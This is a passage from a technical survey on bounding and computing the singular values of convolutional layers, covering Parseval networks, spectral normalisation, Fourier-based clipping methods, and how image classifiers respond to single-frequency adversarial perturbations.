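This changes each singular value σ to σ + βσ(1 − σ²), so values above one fall and values below one rise. The change is small. With β = 0.0003, the value used for two of the datasets, a singular value of 2 becomes 1.9982. Meanwhile, training on the labels moves the weights in other directions. Brau and colleagues point out that the result is close to orthogonal but does not strictly limit the Lipschitz constant.

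Residual connections needed a separate fix because they can raise a block's Lipschitz constant from 1 to 2. Instead of adding the block's input and output, Parseval networks take a weighted average of them, with learned nonnegative weights that sum to one.

Cisse and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They altered the images with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel value up or down by the same amount, in whichever direction increases the error. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly when the norm of the change is about 1 per cent or 2.2 per cent of the image's norm. In adversarial training, half of the images in each training batch were adversarial.

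| Training | CIFAR-10, no change | 1% | 2.2% | CIFAR-100, no change | 1% | 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6 | 76.6 | 67.2 | 79.7 | 44.6 | 34.5 |
| Orthogonal rows only | 95.8 | 78.8 | 61.4 | 81.1 | 50.0 | 33.0 |
| Full Parseval | 96.3 | 81.8 | 69.1 | 80.7 | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| Ordinary, adversarial training | 95.5 | 86.8 | 84.9 | 79.2 | 56.7 | 51.8 |
| Parseval, adversarial training | 96.1 | 86.9 | 84.5 | 80.2 | 58.9 | 39.6 |

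The full method beats ordinary training in every column, by as much as 11 percentage points. But the orthogonality constraint alone does worse than ordinary training against the larger changes, so limiting the layer norms cannot explain all of the improvement. Adversarial training, which puts no limit on any norm, helps more than the Parseval constraints. The attack is also weak, since it takes a single step, and a longer search can find changes that it misses.

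### Penalising the norm, or dividing by it

Orthogonality constrains every singular value, but the spectral norm depends only on the largest. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, penalise only the largest by adding (λ/2) Σ ‖W‖² to the training loss, where the sum runs over the layers and λ sets the strength. This penalty has little effect on the other directions, whereas weight decay, the usual penalty on weight size, shrinks a matrix in all directions and so may discard useful information.

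Yoshida and Miyato estimate the spectral norm by power iteration, which starts with a random vector v and repeatedly multiplies it by W and then by Wᵀ. Each round multiplies the component of v along a singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the most stretched direction eventually dominates. The length of Wv divided by the length of v then approaches the spectral norm from below. Because weights change little from one training step to the next, they keep v between steps and do only one round per step.

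They aimed to improve accuracy on new data and did not test their networks against adversarial attacks. The penalty helped most when training used very large batches of images. With these batches, it raised the accuracy of a DenseNet convolutional network on CIFAR-100 from 63.9 to 69.7 per cent, while weight decay raised it to 67.1. With small batches, weight decay did slightly better.

Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, replaced the penalty with a step that divides W by its estimated spectral norm at every update, so that the largest singular value is one and the others keep their proportions. The "adversarial" in the title refers to the two networks being trained against each other, not to adversarial examples. A generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, and training is unstable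 if the discriminator's output varies too sharply. Spectral normalisation was meant to stabilise training, and it produced images as good as or better than those from earlier methods.

### The flattened kernel

Both papers apply power iteration to a reshaped kernel instead of the matrix of the convolution. The reshaped kernel is a matrix W′ with one row for each output channel and one column for each weight that feeds it. With 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 by 3 kernels, W′ is 64 by 576, whatever the size of the image. Multiplying W′ by one patch of the input gives the outputs at one position, so the norm of W′ is the most that multiplying by W′ can stretch a single patch. In the actual layer, the patches overlap, so changing one pixel affects the outputs at nine positions.

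For a 3 by 3 kernel of nine ones with one input and one output channel, W′ is a single row of nine ones, whose norm is √9 = 3. The true norm is close to 9 for a large image, because brightening every pixel by the same small amount raises each output away from the edges by nine times that amount. The symbol, (1 + 2cos(ω1))(1 + 2cos(ω2)), also has a maximum of 9, at frequency zero. With circular padding the norm is exactly 9. With zero padding on an n by n image it is (1 + 2cos(π/(n + 1)))², which is 8.11 for n = 7 and 8.98 for n = 56.

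For a single channel, the flattened norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With circular padding, this is exactly how much the layer stretches a typical random change. The shortcut therefore measures the layer's response to noise rather than to the worst-case change an attacker looks for.

The error always lies on the dangerous side. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved that

‖W′‖ ≤ true norm ≤ √n ‖W′‖,

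where n is now the largest number of patches that contain the same input value, so √n = 3 for 3 by 3 kernels with a stride of one. The lower bound holds because a change confined to one patch already produces an output of that size. The upper bound holds because cutting the input into patches copies each value at most n times, which multiplies the length of a change by at most √n. How far the true norm exceeds the flattened one depends on the weights:

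| Kernel (3 × 3, one channel) | Flattened norm | True norm on a large image | Three times the flattened norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ones | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 in the centre, −1 on each side, 0 in the corners | 4.47 | 8 | 13.42 |
| 1 in the centre, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Miyato and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the true norm depends on stride and padding, but wrote that it "will only differ by some predefined K". The ratios in the table are 3, 1.79 and 1, so no fixed K can correct the flattened norm. In 2026, Brau and colleagues described the method as dividing by the norm of the convolution itself. It should do so, but the original divided by the flattened norm.

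The difference between the flattened norm and the layer's true norm can invalidate a robustness guarantee. Dividing the all-ones kernel by its flattened norm makes each weight 1/3, but the layer still triples a uniform brightening. In a stack of eight such layers with ReLUs between them, the flattened norms multiply to 1, but on a large enough image a uniform brightening grows almost 6,561-fold, because every layer stretches the same pattern and ReLU leaves positive values unchanged. With a gap of 2, the flattened norms give a certified radius of 1.41, while the true norms support a radius of only 0.0002. Miyato and colleagues state that their normalisation bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network by 1, which holds for fully connected layers but not in general for the convolutional networks they trained.

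Cisse and colleagues flattened the kernel too, but they allowed for the overlap. They divide the layer's output by √(2k + 1) for a one-dimensional kernel of width 2k + 1, and the same argument gives a divisor of 3 for a 3 by 3 kernel. The bound would be valid if the rows were exactly orthonormal. But the division shrinks some layers far more than necessary. A 3 by 3 kernel with a single nonzero weight would have a norm of 1/3, and eight such layers in a row would shrink every change to the input to 1/6,561 of its length.

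The 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues gave a formula for convolutional layers that is correct at stride one and yields 9 for the all-ones kernel. Cisse and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the paper had reached no clear conclusion on how to treat these layers.

### Measuring the convolution itself

Power iteration only needs the results of multiplying vectors by W and Wᵀ, so the matrix W never has to be written out. For a convolutional layer, multiplying by W is the convolution itself, and multiplying by Wᵀ is the transposed convolution that every deep learning library already uses to compute gradients. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) ran power iteration this way in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, which automatically accounts for stride and padding. They compared the true and flattened norms of randomly chosen single-channel kernels and found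 them "very different" every time. They set a hard limit on each layer's norm instead of adding a penalty. Like Yoshida and Miyato, they aimed to improve accuracy on new data.

Tsuzuku and colleagues used the same kind of power iteration for certificates. Power iteration estimates the norm from below, but a certificate needs an upper bound, so they adapted a theorem that derives one from the last two rounds of iteration. With one random starting vector, the theorem guarantees a valid bound with a probability of only about 20 per cent. Taking the largest bound from 128 independent starts reduces the chance of failure to below one in a trillion.

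Lipschitz-margin training trains a network to reach a certified radius c, which the user chooses. Each training step computes an estimate L of the network's Lipschitz bound and adds √2·c·L to every score except that of the correct label. The correct label then has the highest score only if its original lead was large enough to certify the radius c. Scaling up all the scores doesn't help, because L grows with them.

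The bound L includes batch normalisation, which the earlier penalties left out. During training, batch normalisation divides each channel by its own standard deviation. Halving a kernel also halves that deviation, so the output stays the same, and a penalty on the kernel can shrink its norm without making the network less sensitive. Tsuzuku and colleagues argue that batch normalisation cancels the Parseval and spectral norm penalties in this way.

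On a small network for 28 by 28 images, Lipschitz-margin training raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. Attacks on the ordinarily trained network needed changes with a median length of 0.97, so the new guarantee typically covered larger changes than those that fooled the old network. The ordinary network's certified radius was small mostly because its bound on the Lipschitz constant L was loose, at about 40 times an estimate of the true value. Lipschitz-margin training reduced this ratio to 1.4.

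Tsuzuku and colleagues also trained a 16-layer residual network on photographs of house numbers and attacked it with an optimiser that searches for damaging changes over 100 steps. For changes of length 0.5, accuracy was 55 per cent with Lipschitz-margin training, 21 per cent with weight decay, 20 per cent with the spectral norm penalty and 18 per cent with Parseval training. Accuracy on unchanged images was 96.4 per cent with Lipschitz-margin training, compared with 98.3 per cent with weight decay. The median certified radius on this larger network was about 0.03, much smaller than the changes that most of its predictions survived.

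## 2018–2019: Exact singular values when edges wrap around

Power iteration finds the largest singular value of a layer, but a layer with 64 channels on a 56 by 56 grid has 200,704 singular values. In *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018) showed how to compute all of them exactly with a two-line program, for a layer with circular padding and a stride of one. The method also let them lower a layer's large singular values during training while leaving the rest nearly unchanged.

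### One small matrix per frequency

Take a layer with m input channels and m output channels on an n by n grid. The algorithm has three steps:

1. For each of the m² pairs of an input and an output channel, extend the k by k kernel with zero weights to n by n and take its two-dimensional Fourier transform. This gives the pair's symbol at the n² frequencies that fit on the grid.
2. For each frequency, put the m² values into an m by m matrix. This is F(ω1, ω2), the matrix-valued symbol of the layer at that frequency.
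3. Compute the singular values of all n² matrices. Together, these mn² numbers are the singular values of the layer.

No singular value is missing from this list or counted twice. The layer turns a wave with channel amplitudes v into the same wave with amplitudes Fv. Taking v to be each of the m right singular vectors of F at each of the n² frequencies gives mn² inputs. Inputs with different frequencies are perpendicular because their waves are, and inputs with the same frequency are perpendicular because their vectors v are. The outputs are perpendicular for the same reasons, with Fv in place of v. The space has exactly mn² dimensions, so these inputs are a full set of singular vectors.

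Each singular vector is therefore a wave multiplied by a pattern over channels, which sets the wave's strength and shift in each channel. With real weights, the matrices at (ω1, ω2) and (−ω1, −ω2) are complex conjugates and have the same singular values, so the two complex waves combine into real stripes. Nearly all singular values therefore come in equal pairs. The exceptions occur at frequencies that are their own negatives. There are four of these when n is even and one when n is odd.

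A layer with two channels shows how the patterns work. Let its first output be a blur of both channels, using a 3 by 3 kernel of nine weights of 1/9 for each. Let its second output apply the difference kernel (4 in the centre, −1 on each side) to the first channel and subtract the same thing for the second. At frequency zero, the blur has symbol 1 and the difference kernel has symbol 0. At the checkerboard frequency (π, π), the values are 1/9 and 8. The two matrices are

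```
F(0, 0)  =  1   1          F(π, π)  =  1/9   1/9
            0   0                       8    −8
```

In both matrices the singular directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1), up to length. At frequency zero, the layer multiplies the length of an equal change in both channels by √2, or 1.41, and removes a change with opposite signs. At the checkerboard frequency, it multiplies the length of an equal change by 0.16 and that of an opposite change by 8√2, or 11.31. No other frequency gives a larger factor, so the spectral norm is 11.31 on any grid with an even side. Looking at the channel pairs separately would suggest 8, and the flattened kernel from the previous section gives 6.32.

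On a 4 by 4 grid, the algorithm replaces one 32 by 32 matrix with sixteen 2 by 2 matrices. The rank of the layer is the sum of the ranks of these smaller matrices. *Fast circular convolution with periodic kernels* (2026) uses the same decomposition in numerical analysis, where the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value matters for solving equations.

*Deep Layers as Stochastic Solvers* (Bibi, Ghanem and colleagues, 2019) independently found the result for the largest singular value. The paper interprets a linear layer followed by an activation function as one step of an optimisation algorithm. The square of the layer's spectral norm determines the best step size, and it equals the largest eigenvalue, over all frequencies, of F times its conjugate transpose.

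Bibi and colleagues note that a wrapped convolution can reproduce a zero-padded one if the image first gets a border of zeros. For 3 by 3 kernels, one extra row and one extra column are enough, because every weight that crosses an edge then multiplies a zero. The zero-padded layer on an n by n grid is therefore the wrapped layer on an (n + 1) by (n + 1) grid, with inputs limited to those that are zero on the border and the border outputs dropped. Limiting inputs and dropping outputs cannot raise the norm, so the Fourier algorithm gives a true upper bound for zero padding on the larger grid, but its result can be too low on the original grid. Bibi and colleagues left the border out of their experiments because the difference is small on large images.

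### What the computation costs

The direct method writes out the whole matrix and takes on the order of n⁶m³ steps. The Fourier algorithm takes on the order of n²m²(m + log n), where the log n term comes from the Fourier transforms and the m term from the singular values of the small matrices. For 64 channels on a 56 by 56 grid, that is about nine million times fewer steps, ignoring constant factors. Applying the layer to one image takes on the order of n²m²k² steps, so by the same rough count, computing all the singular values takes about as many steps as applying a 3 by 3 layer to eight images.

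*LFA applied to CNNs* (van Betteray, Rottmann and Kahl, 2025) compares the running times of the two methods. On a 16-core processor, the direct method took over 400 seconds for a layer with 16 channels on a 32 by 32 grid. The Fourier algorithm took 2.5 seconds for a layer with 64 times as many singular values (16 channels on a 256 by 256 grid).

Memory is more of a problem, because the transformed kernels have n²m² entries. For the layer with 64 channels, that is 12.8 million entries, about 350 times the number of weights.

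### The singular values of a trained ResNet

Sedghi and colleagues applied the algorithm to ResNet-v2, a pretrained residual image classifier that came with Google's TensorFlow library. They plotted all the singular values of every convolutional layer with a kernel larger than 1 by 1. The layers closest to the input had the largest norms, and the first layer's singular values were much larger than the rest. The number of non-negligible singular values rose over the first layers and fell again towards the end.

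Most of the layers had at least 10,000 singular values of 1 or more. Each of these layers therefore has thousands of perpendicular directions along which it does not shrink a change, so an attacker does not need to find the single worst one. Ten thousand would be 5 per cent of the singular values for a layer with 64 channels on a 56 by 56 grid, and 40 per cent for one with 512 channels on a 7 by 7 grid. The flattened kernel has only m singular values, too few to show this.

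These spectra describe only the convolutions, not the batch normalisation between them, so a large norm in the first layer does not by itself mean that the network amplifies changes there. The formula also ignores stride, which is two in a ResNet's first layer. This can overstate that layer's norm but not understate it, because a larger stride only drops outputs.

### Clipping the singular values

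Sedghi and colleagues clipped the singular values, lowering only those above a cap c to c, whereas spectral normalisation shrinks them all by the same factor. The clipped matrix is the closest to the original among all matrices with a spectral norm of at most c, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries.

The small matrices make it easy to clip the layer's singular values at a cap c. Sedghi and colleagues decompose each F into its singular values and directions, replace every singular value above c with c, multiply the parts back together and reverse the Fourier transform. The result is still a convolution, but its kernel is usually as large as the image. They then discard the weights outside the original k by k window, which changes the singular values again and may push some above c.

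As an example, the table lists the symbol of the difference kernel (−1, 2, −1) on a circle of four samples, before and after clipping with a cap of 2. It covers a constant signal, an alternating signal and the two waves in between.

| Step | Kernel | Constant | In between | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (−1, 2, −1) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Clipped | (−0.5, 1.5, −0.5), and −0.5 two places away | 0 | 2 | 2 |
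| Cut to three weights | (−0.5, 1.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Clipped and cut again | (−0.375, 1.375, −0.375) | 0.625 | 1.375 | 2.125 |
| After many rounds | (−0.333, 1.333, −0.333) | 0.667 | 1.333 | 2 |
| Original divided by two | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

After the first cut, the norm is 2.5, still above the cap of 2. Each further round cuts the excess to a quarter, so the norm approaches the cap. The cuts also let through two thirds of a constant signal, which the original kernel removed completely. This happens because the kernel has only three weights, so lowering its response to one frequency changes its response to others.

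In general, alternating between the two steps converges to a k by k kernel whose norm is within the cap. Sedghi and colleagues found that one round often brought the norm close to the cap, and they ran one round every 100 training steps instead of repeating the steps until they converged. Training changes the weights slowly, so each round continues roughly where the last one stopped. The trained network's norms are near the cap but may exceed it, so a guarantee still requires measuring them at the end.

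Sedghi and colleagues tested clipping on CIFAR-10 with a 32-layer residual network. Without clipping, the network misclassified 6.2 per cent of the test images. A cap of 0.5 reduced the error to 5.3 per cent, and a cap of 1 reduced it to 5.5 per cent. Caps of 2.5 and 3 made little difference because the norms were already between 2.5 and 2.8. They tested the networks only on ordinary photographs and did not attack them, so the improvement is not direct evidence of robustness.

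A cap of 0.1 gave an error of 6.7 per cent, which surprised the researchers because such layers shrink every signal at least tenfold. Batch normalisation probably undid the shrinking, so it is doubtful that the better accuracy came from a smaller Lipschitz constant of the whole network. In 150 combinations of caps and training settings without batch normalisation, clipping still improved the best result and made training less sensitive to the settings.

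Clipping the singular values of the flattened kernel, with the cap tuned separately, matched the exact method's best accuracy on ordinary inputs. The exact method was faster when clipping ran at every training step. It took 11,004 seconds for 10,000 batches, compared with 14,490 seconds for the flattened kernel, probably because a graphics processor can handle the exact method's many small matrices in parallel.

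### Longer strides and fewer channels

Many convolutional layers have a stride of two, which the original algorithm does not cover. *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Senderovich, Bulatova and colleagues, 2022) extends it to any stride s that divides n. For a stride of two, the method splits the image into four smaller ones: the pixels in even rows and even columns, those in even rows and odd columns, and so on. It splits the kernel in the same way. Each piece of the kernel acts on one of the smaller images with a stride of one, and the layer adds up the results. A layer with stride s is therefore a stride-one layer on an n/s by n/s grid with s² times as many input channels, so the Fourier algorithm applies unchanged. (The theorem as printed multiplies the output channels by s² instead, which is correct only if the labels of the input and output channels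 are swapped.) Unlike the 2013 formula of Szegedy and colleagues, this method gives the correct norm for strides above one.

Senderovich and colleagues also reduced the computation by replacing the layer with three in a row: a 1 by 1 convolution that reduces the m channels to r, a k by k convolution on r channels, and a 1 by 1 convolution that returns to m channels. If the last convolution preserves lengths, and the first does too except in the directions it discards, the chain has the same nonzero singular values as the middle layer. The small matrices are then r by r. With r = m/2, computing the singular values takes as little as an eighth of the work, and the transformed kernels take a quarter of the memory. However, the chain cannot represent every kernel that the original layer could.

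Clipping all the layers of a wide residual network with 16.8 million weights took 6.2 minutes without restricting the channels, and reducing them to 192 made it 4.1 times faster. Dividing each layer by an estimate of its norm took 0.6 seconds. On CIFAR-10, capping the singular values at 2 raised the unrestricted network's ordinary accuracy from 95.5 to 96.0 per cent, while capping them at 1 lowered it to 95.3. The method handles stride exactly but still assumes that edges wrap around.

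### Clipping without a Fourier transform

*Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram, 2024) presents FastClip, which works for any stride and any common type of padding. FastClip treats the layer as a black box that computes f(x) = Mx + b. Deep learning libraries can differentiate any such function automatically, and the gradient of ½‖f(x) − f(0)‖² with respect to x is MᵀMx, so computing it performs one round of power iteration. The algorithm finds only the largest singular values, but it can find several at once by running several vectors together and making them perpendicular again after each round.

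FastClip clips the largest singular value σ1 by adjusting the kernel weights with gradient descent until the output for v1, the direction the layer stretches most, is c/σ1 times what it was. Then it finds the new largest singular value and repeats. The kernel keeps its size throughout, so it doesn't need to be truncated. During training, one round of power iteration per step and one clipping every 100 steps are enough to keep up with the changing weights.

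For a fully connected layer, a single gradient step of size 1 lowers σ1 to exactly c. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that they needed smaller steps for convolutions. For example, with the kernel (−1, 2, −1) on four samples and a cap of 2, a full step gives the kernel (1, 0, 1), which flips the alternating signal and doubles the constant one. The step is too large because all three weights move at once and their effects on the alternating signal add up. A third of the step gives (−0.333, 1.333, −0.333), the same kernel that repeated clipping and cutting approaches.

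Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues argue that methods that reset all the singular values at once cannot be correct, because a convolution cannot have arbitrary singular values. For example, most of them must come in equal pairs. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeats this argument. The restriction is real, but the pairing does not prevent clipping, because equal singular values stay equal when clipped. The small size of the kernel prevents exact clipping in one step.

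Their complaint about padding and stride is stronger. They trained a small network with a target norm of 1 and four settings for its convolutional layer, including mirrored edges and a stride of two. Of the methods they compared, including those of Miyato et al., Gouk et al. and Senderovich et al., only FastClip reached the target in all four. They also measured the error from treating other kinds of padding as circular. Averaged over 100 random kernels, this error grew with kernel size and the number of channels. But these are absolute errors, and the norm of a random kernel also grows with both, so the relative error may grow much less.

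FastClip can also clip a convolution and the batch normalisation after it as a single linear map. This matters because the norm of the batch normalisation rose when only the convolution was clipped, and the clipped networks resisted attacks much better without batch normalisation.

### Working directly with frequencies

Van Betteray and colleagues compute F at each frequency directly instead of using the fast Fourier transform. A 3 by 3 kernel has only nine weights for each pair of channels, so F at each frequency is a sum of nine terms. Researchers who solve differential equations numerically call this technique local Fourier analysis. For a stride of one and circular padding, it removes the logarithmic term from the number of operations, which then grows as n²m³.

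The gain is small because both methods spend most of their time computing the singular values of the small matrices. With 16 channels, local Fourier analysis was 1.09 times as fast as the fast Fourier transform on a 256 by 256 grid and 1.44 times as fast on a 16,384 by 16,384 grid, where there are 4.29 billion singular values. The fast Fourier transform was faster on 4 by 4 and 8 by 8 grids. Even on the largest grid, nearly nine tenths of the time saved came from how the program arranges the matrices in memory, which speeds up the last step. For the grids in an ordinary image classifier, the choice between the two methods hardly matters.

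Van Betteray and colleagues also compared the singular values for wrapped edges with the true ones for zero padding, using layers with 16 channels. The two sets clearly differed on 4 by 4 and 8 by 8 grids but were nearly the same at 32 by 32, as expected if wrapping is least accurate in the deepest layers of a classifier.

In *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors*, Margaryan and Hamelryck (2026) store and train the Fourier coefficients directly, so they don't need to transform the kernel. For a one-dimensional layer with one channel, the spectral norm is the largest magnitude among these coefficients. With several channels, the small matrix for each frequency is already stored, and only its singular values need to be computed. A cap on the singular values would hold exactly, because the layer doesn't have to be converted back to a small kernel. But the layer's kernel can be as large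 as the image, so Margaryan and Hamelryck can drop the high frequencies to limit the number of weights. Their layers have circular padding by construction, so the computed norm is that of the layer the network actually uses.

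## 2018–2026: Are networks fooled along the frequencies their layers amplify?

With circular padding, the singular vectors of a stride-one convolutional layer are waves, whatever its weights. If amplification by the layers explains adversarial examples, adding the right wave to an image should fool a network. Because different networks share these waves, one wave might fool many of them. This would help explain why adversarial examples carry over from one network to another, a question that Szegedy and colleagues left open in 2013.

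### From one layer to a linear network

In *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) derived this prediction for a stack of stride-one layers with circular padding and no activation functions. At each frequency, the layers' matrices multiply into one matrix for the whole stack, so the stack's singular vectors are also waves. Batch normalisation only rescales the rows of these matrices, and a residual connection adds the identity to their product, so neither mixes frequencies. A longer stride mixes them, so a singular vector may then combine several waves.

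The frequencies the stack amplifies most still depend on its weights. Real networks also have activation functions, and Tsuzuku and Sato acknowledged that the linear approximation may be poor for deep networks. They expected single waves to disturb the hidden layers anyway.

### Adding one wave to an image

The single Fourier attack adds the same wave to every colour channel of every image. The attacker tries each frequency on a batch of images and keeps the one that changes the most predicted labels. This requires only the network's predictions, not its weights. The table gives the percentage of predictions that changed on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when the attack changed each colour value by at most 10 on the 0–255 scale.

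| Network | CIFAR-10, random noise | CIFAR-10, best wave | CIFAR-100, random noise | CIFAR-100, best wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 5.0 | 63.3 | 13.0 | 83.4 |
| Wide ResNet | 8.1 | 82.3 | 26.4 | 93.7 |
| VGG | 6.8 | 72.2 | 25.9 | 95.8 |
| DenseNet | 5.4 | 50.7 | 22.5 | 72.3 |

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Tsuzuku and Sato used one wave against four networks. It changed 35 to 50 per cent of the predictions, compared with 8 to 12 per cent for random noise. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) had already shown that a single optimised change can fool a network on most images. The best optimised change for each of the four networks altered 46 to 65 per cent of the predictions, so one plain wave has much of the effect of an optimised change.

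Two comparisons suggest that convolution causes the sensitivity to waves. Raising a single pixel to full brightness changed almost no predictions, although on a 32 by 32 image this change can be slightly larger than the wave (a Euclidean norm of up to 1.7, against about 1.5). Fully connected networks, which have no convolutions, were mostly much less sensitive to waves.

The damaging frequencies also lie close together, because the symbol of a 3 by 3 kernel is a sum of only nine slowly varying terms and so cannot be large at one frequency and tiny at the next.

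The prediction did less well on MNIST's handwritten digits, where waves three times as strong changed fewer than 1 per cent of classifications in three of the four networks. Tsuzuku and Sato also noticed that LeNet and DenseNet tended to resist waves better than the other networks, and suggested that max pooling protects them by mixing frequencies. That seems doubtful, because VGG also uses max pooling and was among the most sensitive.

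A larger gap in the evidence is that the experiments' five questions don't include whether the damaging frequencies are the ones at which the trained layers' symbols peak. The results show that convolutional networks are sensitive to waves, but not that the layers' singular values predict which waves they are sensitive to.

### Why one layer's spectrum can mislead

Even without activation functions, a layer may remove the wave that the previous layer amplifies most. For example, the smoothing kernel (1, 2, 1)/4 removes the wave that the difference kernel (−1, 2, −1) amplifies most. With several channels, the second layer can also respond only weakly to a wave because of how the first layer distributes it across channels.

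A ReLU between the two kernels changes the outcome. The difference kernel gives zero everywhere on a uniform grey signal. Adding the alternating change +1, −1, +1, −1 to that signal makes the kernel's output 4, −4, 4, −4, which the ReLU turns into 4, 0, 4, 0. This is the sum of a constant signal of 2 and an alternating signal of size 2. The smoothing kernel removes the alternating part and leaves the constant, so the output is 2, 2, 2, 2. The change comes out twice as large and at a different frequency. Without the ReLU, the two kernels would erase this change and could not enlarge any other.

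When a network processes an ordinary photograph, a ReLU passes a small change at positions where its input is positive and blocks it elsewhere. These positions depend on the photograph, so the same wave added to different photographs produces different mixtures of frequencies.

A network's Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. Multiplying it by a small change in the input gives approximately the resulting change in the output. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) used the Jacobian from the input image to a hidden layer, which includes the effect of every convolution and ReLU in between. They stacked the Jacobians for 64 photographs and used a form of power iteration to find the single change that disturbs the hidden layer most across all 64. Their "singular vectors" are not the Euclidean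 ones, because they limited the change to each pixel value and gave extra weight to the largest changes in the hidden layer, but the idea is the same.

With a limit of 10 brightness steps, the best change for each network altered 60 per cent of VGG-19's predictions on 50,000 photographs, 52 per cent of VGG-16's and 44 per cent of ResNet-50's. The method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reportedly needs about 3,000 images to do as well. The change made for VGG-19 also fooled VGG-16 (60 per cent) and ResNet-50 (47 per cent) more often than the changes made for those networks.

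More amplification did not reliably mean more damage, however. These are the figures for four hidden layers of VGG-19, from the earliest to the latest:

| Hidden layer | Largest singular value | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Second pooling layer | 785 | 60% |
| Block 3, first convolution | 1,275 | 33% |
| Block 3, second convolution | 1,601 | 50% |
| Block 3, third convolution | 3,064 | 52% |

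The most damaging perturbation came from the layer with the smallest singular value. This can happen because later layers can shrink what an earlier layer amplifies, and the perturbation that most disturbs a hidden layer need not be the one that most changes the scores. Comparing networks rather than layers, Khrulkov and Oseledets saw a rough correspondence between singular values and vulnerability, with generally larger values in VGG-19 than in VGG-16, and in VGG-16 than in ResNet-50. But three networks are too few to support such a claim, and in the four layers where they report values for both VGG networks, the values are larger in VGG-16.

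### Absum: penalising the sum of the weights

If sensitivity to waves comes from the kernels, changing the kernels should reduce it. In *Absum*, Kanai, Ida and colleagues (2019) first tried clipping the layers' singular values, as Sedghi and colleagues do, to limit each layer's spectral norm. This worked, but they judged it too slow. Training a ResNet-18 on 32 by 32 images took about ten times as long as with their own method, and they could not run it on images wider than 256 pixels.

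Penalising the sum of the absolute values of a kernel's weights takes much less computation, and it limits the symbol because no value of the symbol can exceed that sum. But a penalty strong enough to help pushes all the weights towards zero, and the network then fails to learn its task. Absum instead penalises the absolute value of the plain sum, so positive and negative weights can cancel. The kernel (−1, 2, −1) has an absolute sum of 4 but a plain sum of 0, so Absum does not penalise it.

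Kanai and colleagues justify this by pointing out that a ReLU never outputs a negative number. A layer's output can be as large as the sum of its weights' absolute values only if the input is negative wherever the weight is negative, which cannot happen after a ReLU. But this argument does not cover changes to the input, which can be negative because an attacker can lower some values and raise others. The sum of the weights is the symbol's value f(0), the response to a constant signal. Absum therefore restrains only that frequency, and not others such as the alternating wave that (−1, 2, −1) amplifies most.

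Absum nevertheless helped against waves of many frequencies. One possible reason is that a ReLU turns part of a wave into a constant, as in the example above, and kernels whose weights sum to zero remove constants. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 under single waves of up to 10 brightness steps, both averaged over all frequencies and at the worst frequency.

| Method | CIFAR-10, no change | Average wave | Worst wave | CIFAR-100, no change | Average wave | Worst wave |
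|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 94.7 | 69.1 | 11.4 | 67.1 | 43.0 | 5.2 |
| Absolute sum | 93.4 | 66.4 | 15.6 | 71.7 | 39.0 | 9.8 |
| Absum | 89.7 | 79.1 | 53.9 | 68.7 | 48.7 | 16.3 |
| Clipped singular values | 88.4 | 85.6 | 74.0 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 45.1 |

Clipping did better than Absum against waves on both datasets, with some loss of ordinary accuracy. The exception was the worst wave on photographs of house numbers, where Absum scored 73.7 per cent and clipping 62.9. Kanai and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences mean little.

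They also used projected gradient descent, a stronger attack that takes many small steps in directions that increase the error. When they computed the changes using a separately trained copy of the network, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.9 per cent with clipping, 26.3 with Absum and 15.9 with neither. This supports the idea that a shared sensitivity to waves helps attacks made on one network work on another. The results on house numbers are evidence against this, since the network without any penalty did best there, at 54.4 per cent.

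Absum improved accuracy against the same attack aimed directly at the network only when combined with adversarial training. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 48.8 to 49.4 per cent for changes of up to 8 brightness steps, while clipping gave 48.7. On MNIST, under the largest changes, Absum raised accuracy from 84.9 to 90.8 per cent, while clipping lowered it to 76.9. Clipping also changed which frequencies the CIFAR-10 network was vulnerable to, as gradient attacks on the clipped network used mostly low frequencies. An attacker who can follow the gradient is not limited to a single wave, and evidently finds other directions when the most sensitive waves stop working.

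### Data and training also choose the frequencies

Training sets a layer's weights, which determine how much the layer amplifies each wave. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained the same Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 in three ways and tested it with waves of a fixed norm. After ordinary training, the network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on images with random noise each made it much more robust to high frequencies and slightly less robust to the lowest.

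The same shift appears with more natural disturbances. Adversarial training raised accuracy on images with impulse noise, which has a lot of high-frequency content, from 54 to 69 per cent. It lowered accuracy on images with simulated fog, which is mostly low-frequency, from 90 to 73 per cent.

Yin and colleagues then trained a network on random noise with the same frequency content as the fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74 to 46 per cent. So researchers cannot always predict a disturbance's effect from its frequencies.

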